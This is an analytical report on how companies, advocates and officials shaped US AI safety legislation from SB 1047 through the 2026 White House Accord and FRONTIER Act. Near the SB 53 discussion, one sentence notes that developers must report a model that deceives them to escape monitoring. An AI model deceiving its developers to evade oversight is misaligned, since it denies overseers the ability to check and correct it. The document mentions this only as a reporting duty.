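State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in early 2024. By July it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol and to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have written guidance for developers. The state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred.

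On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and offered to support the bill if legislators accepted its amendments. It wanted developers to decide what went into their own protocols. The state would step in early only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a catastrophe did happen, a company with a poor protocol would be more likely to be liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to:

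- abolish the Frontier Model Division
- remove criminal penalties
- drop a requirement for cloud providers to check their customers
- take contractors out of the whistleblower rules
- allow 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report a safety incident

About three weeks later the committee passed an amended bill that abolished the division, removed the criminal penalties for perjury and limited lawsuits filed before harm had occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). On 21 August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This is an unusually clear case of a company changing an AI bill, because the request has a date, the changes match it and the sponsor acknowledged the connection. Wiener did have a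 reason to overstate Anthropic's influence, since a developer's goodwill made his bill look moderate.

Anthropic's letter mattered more for some clauses than for others. Pluribus News noted that abolishing the division probably made the bill cheaper, and KQED reported that California had a massive budget deficit at the time. An appropriations committee looks for savings, so it might have cut the division without hearing from Anthropic. Limiting lawsuits would have saved much less, so the letter is a better explanation for that change. Start-up founders and investors had also attacked the criminal penalties, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for their removal.

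Wiener also turned down several of the requests. In his August letter, Amodei complained that the bill still had the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. The bill also made outside audits mandatory and let a state agency set binding requirements for the auditors. The version that reached Newsom still created a Board of Frontier Models, so it kept part of the regulator that Anthropic had wanted to remove.

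Some California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. They wrote to Newsom on 15 August, just before the committee acted, which was too late to have had much effect on the amendments. Four days later House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the Assembly's speaker for the improvements but said the bill still had substantial problems. Any influence these letters had was more likely on the governor.

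### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that the bill might give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

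His first reason, that small companies can build dangerous models too, matches an argument the industry's trade associations were making. But he rejected two other common arguments against the bill. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, whereas OpenAI had opposed the bill mainly because it wanted federal rules instead.

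A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If his main objection to SB 1047 had been its narrow scope, he should have disliked SB 53 even more. The two bills differ most in how much they demand of developers, so he was probably more worried about the burden on companies than his veto message suggests.

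Newsom's worry could have come from lobbying, but he also had reasons of his own. His veto message pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and any governor of the state would hesitate to sign a bill those companies called ruinous. CalChamber made the same economic case when it welcomed the veto. Its statement shows that the state's business lobby got the outcome it wanted, but not that Newsom would have signed the bill without the lobbying.

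### How SB 53 began

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its June 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more about their safety practices. It also favoured reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and evaluation by independent third parties.

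The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an early version of Wiener's new bill, SB 53, that contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the experts had reported, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He left out SB 1047's rules on liability, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. He ended one message announcing the expanded bill with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

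SB 53 never contained a liability provision, so nobody needed to lobby against one. Wiener had just lost SB 1047, which did contain one, and could guess that another such bill would fail too. The campaign against SB 1047 may therefore have had its largest effect on its successor, SB 53, though the veto message would have made a sponsor cautious even without the campaign.

A comparison of Anthropic's 2024 requests with both bills shows how far the starting point had moved:

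| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| No separate regulator for frontier models | Partly met | Met |
| Companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly met | Met |
| No customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Met |
| 15 days to report incidents | Refused | Met, but 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| No contractors in the whistleblower rules | Refused | Met |
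| Liability after a catastrophe depends on the quality of the protocol | Met | Absent |

The close match doesn't show that Wiener worked from Anthropic's letter. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents could have come from the European Union's AI Act, which sets the same deadline for most serious incidents and which legislative staff named as one of SB 53's inspirations. SB 53 also lacks a liability rule, though in August 2024 Anthropic had described "harder incentives" as essential, because under transparency rules alone a company could publish a weak plan and risk only public disapproval. Anthropic still supported SB 53, which fines companies that break their own plans but doesn't penalize weak plans.

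One clause of SB 53 can be traced to Anthropic with more confidence. On 7 July 2025 the company published a proposal for transparency rules that mentioned a revenue threshold of $100 million. Nine days later the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described an amendment that added the same threshold to the bill, and cited Anthropic's proposal as a source for the figure. The experts' report can't have been the source, because it called thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable".

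### The last weeks of SB 53

The same committee strengthened the bill in July by requiring annual independent audits. The audits would start in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market first. The committee relied on the experts' argument that developers should not be the only judges of their own safety. Wiener agreed to the change.

The audit requirement stayed in the bill for about six weeks. Legislators rewrote much of the bill between 29 August and 5 September. When it returned to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee's staff listed how the text had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The bill no longer required audits or protected contractors who reported dangers, and its maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Companies could keep private their assessments of models they used internally. If someone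 stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer had to report the theft only if it led to death or injury.

Committee staff rarely explain amendments so directly. Their explanation is strong evidence that opposition changed the bill, but weaker evidence of which opponents mattered. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for recent improvements and asked for more. They still objected to provisions including the $1 million penalty, the whistleblower rules and the quarterly reports on internal models.

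Not every amendment on the staff's list matches what the letter requested. Legislators had raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, supposedly to meet opponents' concerns, but these three groups did not want the law to depend on a developer's size at all. They argued, as they had against SB 1047, that small companies could build dangerous models. Some other party must have wanted the higher figure, or legislators chose it themselves.

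Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also described AI companies' lobbying on whistleblowers. He told the San Francisco Public Press that the companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing trade secrets. Gandhi's side made the concessions, so he had little reason to exaggerate the companies' role. He also said that Encode took their concern seriously, which suggests that the sponsors were partly persuaded.

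Finding out who asked for the other changes is harder. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet. Wiener said he could not remember many of the details. When the newspaper asked for his correspondence, the Senate Rules Committee withheld it under an exemption for legislators' records.

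The governor's office's presence in those talks matters because a senator whose last bill was vetoed will probably accept from the governor's staff what he would refuse from a lobbyist. If Newsom's aides asked for the audits to be removed, the companies' influence depends on what they had told the aides, and the available documents don't cover that. The governor's experts had recommended third-party evaluation, so he can't simply have been following their advice. They had also recorded complaints that few qualified auditors existed, but the 2030 start date was meant to solve that problem.

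One late change made the bill stricter. In July its definition of a catastrophe required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but by September the threshold was 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, had asked Wiener at a hearing why he had chosen 100. Her question, rather than paid lobbying, is the most likely cause of the change.

The Assembly left little time for anyone to examine the new text. The only committee hearing on it was on 11 September, and each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each (transcript in CalMatters, 2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 57 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

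OpenAI never endorsed SB 53. It had asked Newsom to treat any company that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law grants roughly half of that request by letting a state office accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict. This looks like a concession to OpenAI, and it also suited Newsom, who wanted Washington to adopt national standards.

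### OpenAI's subpoenas

During the negotiations over SB 53, OpenAI was also defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, and it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had opposed the plan. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a demand for documents, including his private messages about SB 53. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that also supported the bill, received a subpoena too.

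OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had intervened in the case on Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who funded the group. A party to a lawsuit may look for evidence that an opponent is secretly paying its critics. But Encode said that Musk did not fund it, and messages about a state transparency law have no obvious connection to OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

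There is no sign that the subpoenas changed the bill. Encode remained a sponsor, and the committee's September list of supporters still included the Midas Project. The subpoenas could have reduced lobbying, since a group with a handful of staff has to pay lawyers and spend time on documents that it would otherwise spend on legislators. Other groups may also hesitate to criticise a company that uses subpoenas this way. Comparing drafts can't detect whether groups held back letters they would otherwise have written.

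### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. The New York sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, had written a tougher bill, which barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's governor can ask for changes after a bill has passed. She signs the original, and the legislature then passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that makes the changes. On 9 December Governor Kathy Hochul sent the RAISE Act's sponsors a draft that crossed out their whole text. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the replacement copied SB 53 with minimal changes, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) confirmed this through people who had seen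 the draft. Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless she got her changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

After ten days of bargaining the sponsors had recovered a little:

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk | Release banned | No ban | No ban |
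| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, less if death is imminent | 72 hours |
| Which incidents count | Includes some that have not yet caused harm | California's narrower definition | California's narrower definition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, and the rewritten version was law by the end of March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press estimated that the wording of the industry-friendly provisions was about 95% the same as California's.

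People in the industry had asked for almost exactly this. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that a representative of the trade group Tech:NYC had recently said the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like the California law. OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future had lobbied Hochul for the same thing. A group linked to Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the bill and sent New Yorkers text messages opposing it. Gounardes said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks.

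Campaign donations don't by themselves explain which side Hochul chose, because both sides raised money for her. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway held fundraisers, and the bill's supporters held one that Bores co-hosted and that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected her of delaying her decision to collect from both sides. If they were right, the donations may explain why she took six months to decide.

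Hochul also had ordinary reasons to prefer California's text. MultiState found that she asks for changes to about one in seven of the bills she receives, more than any previous governor. Another Democratic governor had just signed SB 53, so it was easy to defend as a safety law. Companies would find it simpler to follow one set of rules in two large states. President Trump was about to order his administration to challenge state AI laws, and a state with the same rules as California would be less exposed than one with the strictest rules in the country.

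Industry pressure probably helped produce the rewrite. The request came before the rewrite and matches it almost perfectly, and one of the bill's sponsors says the pressure affected the talks. It is unclear whether Hochul would have done the same without it. Gounardes said that her office insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors "could not get them to see our point of view", but she could have firmly preferred that approach herself or been repeating what lobbyists had told her.

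When a state copies another state's law, it also copies the concessions in it. The RAISE Act as passed in June could require a company to report stolen model weights before anyone was hurt. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the senator's office considered such a theft enough of a red flag to report. California's SB 53 had a similar requirement until September, when legislators limited it to thefts that led to death or injury. Hochul's office included that limit when it copied SB 53. Whoever obtained the change in California therefore got it in New York too, possibly without having to ask again.

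The San Francisco Public Press calls both laws exercises in documenting disasters after they happen. This is mostly fair, but SB 53 also covers some cases in which nobody has been hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### How strong is the evidence for each change?

| Bill and provision | What happened | Who asked for the change | Evidence that the request mattered |
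|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: lawsuits before harm | Weakened | Anthropic | Strong: dated letter, close match, sponsor's acknowledgement |
| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division | Dropped, some powers moved | Anthropic and others | Moderate: it also saved money |
| SB 1047: customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Anthropic wanted them removed | The request failed |
| SB 53: $100 million revenue threshold | Added | Anthropic | Strong: the committee cited its proposal |
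| SB 53: rise to $500 million | Weakened | Unclear | Weak: leading trade groups opposed size thresholds |
| SB 53: independent audits | Added, then dropped | Experts for; unnamed opponents against | Strong for opposition in general, weak for any one company |
| SB 53: protection for contractors | Dropped | AI companies | Fairly strong: a co-sponsor's testimony about whistleblower rules |
| SB 53: deaths or injuries in a catastrophe | Cut from 100 to 50 | Bauer-Kahan | Fairly strong: she questioned the number at a hearing |
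| RAISE: ban on unsafe releases | Dropped | Tech:NYC, OpenAI and Leading the Future, by asking for California's model | Moderate: Hochul had her own reasons |
| RAISE: 72-hour deadline | Kept | The bill's sponsors | Strong: Hochul had proposed 15 days |

The evidence that lobbying had an effect is strongest for narrow clauses and weakest for decisions that affected a whole bill. This is partly because anyone can check whether a company that asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours got them, while a governor weighing a veto hears from hundreds of people and can choose which reasons to publish. Notes from the governors' offices would help more than further letters from companies, especially if they recorded what Newsom's staff wanted from SB 53 before the August talks and when Hochul's staff first considered using California's text.

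### Audits return in 2026

California deleted the audits, but in 2026 Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Its passage is evidence that the industry can't always get audits removed from bills. However, some large developers had become friendlier to outside checks by then, so it doesn't show that Illinois legislators defeated the industry.

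OpenAI and Anthropic both backed two California bills on such checks that year. AB 1405 would register AI auditors with the state and set standards for their conduct. SB 813 would have the state recognise private organisations that verify the safety of AI models, a scheme much like the one Dean Ball has proposed. As first written in 2025, neither bill required developers to hire an auditor.

A company can therefore support both bills without accepting the compulsory audits that California removed from SB 53. It may even prefer the bills, since an approved private verifier could make compulsory audits look unnecessary. But opponents of compulsory audits argued in 2025 that there were too few competent auditors, and companies will find that argument harder to use again if AB 1405's state register works.

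The first version of SB 813 offered certified developers a defence when people sued them over harm caused by their models. Support for a version without that defence would be better evidence that a company wants oversight. In Illinois, the timing of support matters because a developer that publicly backed compulsory audits before the outcome was clear gave up more than one that endorsed them once they were certain to pass.

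### Child safety and the threat of a ballot

In 2025 Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Common Sense Media, a large advocacy group for children and families, sponsored the bill. Newsom vetoed it in October, two weeks after he signed SB 53, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using such products.

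Technology companies had lobbied against AB 1064 with a similar argument, so this veto, like the one in 2024, does not show whether Newsom accepted the industry's reasoning or reached that view on his own. On the same day, he signed SB 243, a milder bill on companion chatbots. He therefore probably did not oppose all regulation of them, but he may have chosen the milder bill because companies objected to it less.

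In California, citizens can bypass the governor by collecting enough signatures to put a proposed law to a public vote. Soon after the veto, Common Sense Media filed an initiative with many of AB 1064's protections. OpenAI filed a rival initiative in December. In January 2026 the two organisations announced they had merged their proposals and would campaign together, with OpenAI promising at least $10 million.

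The order of events suggests that Common Sense Media changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI had no initiative of its own until the group filed one, and a company facing a popular measure on children's safety has good reason to want to help write it. The merger spared Common Sense Media an expensive fight against a rival measure and let OpenAI help write rules it would have to obey. Competing measures can also confuse voters into rejecting both, so each side had a reason to settle even if it disliked the other's text.

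OpenAI was also under pressure from lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company, and other families followed. OpenAI was adding parental controls before Common Sense Media filed its initiative. It might have supported some law on children and chatbots anyway, but the initiative gave it a deadline and a specific text to negotiate over.

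## Who shaped the fight over a single national AI rule?

AI companies sell the same models in every state, so one state's law can affect what they do everywhere. Since 2025 they have asked Congress and the president for preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. By December 2026 they had obtained an executive order, a White House framework and a voluntary accord, but no statute.

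### One rule or no rule?

A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Ohio, so California's legislators can end up regulating a product used by Ohioans, who can't vote for them. This is a better argument for a single national rule than the companies' convenience. States may also define AI products differently. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a debate in December 2026 that such differences hurt small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. As an example of a conflict, he cited some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

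For frontier models the conflict is smaller, since New York copied most of its law from California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

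Opponents suspect that the push for a single national rule would end with no rule at all, because Congress could block state AI laws immediately and then fail to agree on a replacement, as it has failed to agree on most technology laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said in the same debate that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He objected even to a three-year block, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

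Much depends on what happens to a state that is stricter than Washington. In an invented example, one state makes developers report safety incidents within 24 hours, another allows 15 days, and a third has no rule. Congress could pass a moratorium that blocks state rules and puts nothing in their place. It could also set a 72-hour deadline, either as a ceiling that no state may exceed or as a floor that states may build on. A company would then face these deadlines:

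| State's own rule | Moratorium | Federal ceiling | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | None | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| 15 days | None | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| No rule | None | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Only a federal ceiling, which bars states from setting stricter rules, gives companies one deadline to meet. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants something close to a federal floor, which would let states go further. He thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

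### The ten-year moratorium

The first serious attempt at preemption was a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years. House Republicans added it to their tax and spending bill in May 2025. OpenAI had proposed in March that federal law override pending state AI laws, and Meta, Google, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz had also pressed for national rules. The companies' requests roughly match the moratorium, but Republicans who disliked regulation, particularly California's, could have come up with the idea themselves.

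The tax bill was an attractive place to put the moratorium because the Senate could pass it with a simple majority and Republicans badly wanted it to pass. The bill was also long, and the moratorium got through the House partly because few people were paying attention to it. The House approved the bill by 215 votes to 214, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican, later said that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill because of it.

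Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money, to satisfy Senate rules on what a budget bill may contain. By then opponents had organised. They included more than 100 organisations, 40 state attorneys general from both parties and a group of Republican governors. The attorneys general stood to lose laws they enforced. Child-safety groups wanted states to be able to act on chatbots, and AI safety advocates feared a decade without rules on frontier models. Populist conservatives such as Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, distrusted large technology companies.

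These groups agreed on little else, but the moratorium threatened all their projects. Federalism also brought the coalition Republican officeholders, who had powers of their own to defend. AI safety groups could not have supplied these allies themselves, and a senator would find it much harder to dismiss a letter from her own governor than one from a safety nonprofit.

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republicans could defeat it. This made the vote of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, important. Her state had passed a law against cloning singers' voices, and she had long campaigned on children's safety online. In late June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on both subjects. Critics replied that the compromise's language on "undue or disproportionate" burdens on AI could cancel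 the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and proposed removing the clause.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Blackburn's reversal is the best evidence that advocacy mattered, because it followed an objection to a specific phrase. She also had other reasons, including Tennessee's law and a campaign for governor that she announced that August. A majority opposed this moratorium, but the vote doesn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption. Even Cruz voted for removal, since senators gained nothing by defending the clause once it was certain to lose.

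### From Congress to the president

Supporters tried again in November, when House leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly backed the idea. Many of the same state officials, advocates and populist Republicans objected, and in early December the leaders left it out.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The companies' turn from Congress to the White House is an example of what political scientists call venue shopping, in which a group that loses in one institution takes its request to another where it has better odds. The companies needed a majority in each chamber of Congress, but an executive order required only Trump, who already agreed with them.

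The price of the easier venue was a weaker instrument, since a president can't repeal a state law. The order instead relied on three kinds of pressure:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband funds, much as Cruz had proposed.
- **Agency statements.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when existing federal law already overrides state rules on AI.

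Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave states free to regulate child safety, data-centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. The House's moratorium had no exemption for child safety. The coalition no longer controlled where the decision was made, but its most popular argument, child safety, had probably changed what the White House was willing to ask for.

The lawsuits and agency statements had produced no court ruling by late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FTC voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, federal law would override a measure like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

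At first glance, the order seems to have succeeded in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people when they use AI in certain decisions. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing duties.

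But Colorado's law was in trouble well before the order. Businesses had disliked it from the start, Polis had signed it with reservations, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025 after failing to agree on amendments. The lawsuits may have hurried the rewrite or made it more favourable to industry, but they can't have started it.

Other states mostly kept pursuing AI regulation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

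Companies lobbied for preemption throughout this period, but they lost in Congress in July 2025 and got an executive order from the White House that December. The change of venue explains the different outcomes better than lobbying alone. It also explains why the order achieved so little, because Congress still held the authority to override state laws.

### Back to Congress in 2026

The White House returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework recommending a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

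Two members of the House then proposed safety duties in exchange for preemption. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the Californian Republican who had earlier turned against licensing, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that, in return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced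 AI.

On 23 July the pair introduced a more limited bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on those developers for transparency about risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI.

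The criticism probably helped to narrow the bill, since the two texts were only seven weeks apart, though Trahan may have expected from the start to bargain down. Nine organisations praised the new version in a statement from her office. CCIA, which had asked for a single national standard, was not among them. The new version included such a standard but also imposed duties.

### A few people near the president

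Technology investors had unusual access to the administration during the fight. Executive Order 14365 required the Commerce Department to consult the office of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, among others, when it listed onerous state laws, and made Sacks joint author of the proposed federal law. Another adviser, Krishnan, had worked at Andreessen Horowitz.

In an essay on what he calls the "tech right", Leicht argues that technology investors bring the president expertise, money and business connections, but hardly any voters. Christian conservatives can threaten not to vote in states that Republicans need, while software engineers mostly live in California, which Republicans won't win anyway. The party can therefore let investors decide questions that few voters care about, such as cryptocurrency, but it has to bargain with stronger factions once a subject becomes prominent.

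He thinks this is why the tech right, seeing that it would lose a prominent fight, did not push hard for the moratorium in July 2025. That is a guess about motives, and failed private lobbying would look much the same from outside. The theory would also explain Sacks's attacks on AI safety advocates. No Republican senator belonged to their movement, so he could blame them for state regulation without starting a quarrel within his party. Attacking Republicans who worried about jobs or children would have been riskier.

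The events of 2026 fit the theory fairly well. In May, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI, but Sacks persuaded him in a single phone call to cancel on the day of the ceremony, according to Politico reporting summarised in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* by the Chinese business journalist 张. In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose voluntary reviews can give the government up to 30 days' exclusive access to a new model before its wider release. Without the text of the May order, nobody outside the White House can tell whether Sacks's call weakened the order or only delayed it.

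Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months to sell H200 chips to China, and the administration agreed in December 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that chip exports later came under closer scrutiny and that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026 the administration considered stricter oversight than voluntary review. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and must approve changes to its rules. The AI body would have examined advanced models before their release, whereas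 FINRA does little vetting of financial products before they reach the market.

Sacks opposed the plan. He compared it to a motor-vehicle licensing office where models would wait in a queue, and preferred voluntary ratings like those of the film industry. On a podcast in August, he said the film studios' association had prevented more intrusive government intervention by promoting standards. Critics usually have to infer that a voluntary standard is meant to forestall a binding one, but Sacks, a supporter, gave that as an advantage.

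Mark Zuckerberg raised the proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog with Trump when the president phoned him in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call*, which relays Politico's reporting, gives two accounts. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another person said that he asked Trump only to appoint people who shared the president's preference for light regulation, not to drop the plan. Such appointments might have helped Meta more than dropping the plan, because a regulator whose leaders dislike regulating can do little harm to the companies it oversees and makes a stricter one look unnecessary.

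Six weeks later the White House had an agreement that Zuckerberg had drafted. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reports that five people described Zuckerberg to Politico as the agreement's chief architect, and two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

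Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several others). Each signatory promised four layers of control:

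1. Monitoring of its models during training and use, including safeguards against unintended hacking
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

On paper, the outside auditor adds a check missing from California's SB 53, which lost its compulsory audits a year earlier partly because of industry opposition. But each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the Accord sets no common testing method, and Stan points out that it has no penalties or timetable. A company that ignores the Accord risks only embarrassment, whereas California can fine a developer for breaking its published safety plan.

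The evidence that a company leader shaped this text is unusually strong, because several people independently identified the drafter and the draft preceded the meeting. It is harder to show that the Accord displaced another proposal. The most likely candidate is the FINRA-style body, which the White House was still considering in early September before it endorsed what Trump called "self-policing". But Sacks had also opposed that plan, and Vice President JD Vance openly preferred working with companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The plan could easily have failed without Zuckerberg's draft.

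Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, had already observed that every binding review proposed in Washington ended up voluntary. The Accord is also voluntary, but its text leaves open that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a signatory, called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks, an ally of the president, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI also signed, three weeks after calling for mandatory national rules.

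On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which postpones any larger decision until early 2027.

### A Democratic Congress and a federal floor

The companies may have hoped that the Accord would satisfy Congress, but the November elections made that unlikely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on preemption. Still, a few advisers could no longer settle AI policy quietly.

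On 19 November Trahan announced that she was changing the FRONTIER Act's standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. She also planned wider incident reporting and new audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

EPIC and other opponents had been asking for much of this for months. Then, in November, Trahan's party won the House, and she needed fewer Republican votes there. The change in party control therefore best explains the timing, though the advocates' earlier work probably helps explain why she chose a floor over some other concession.

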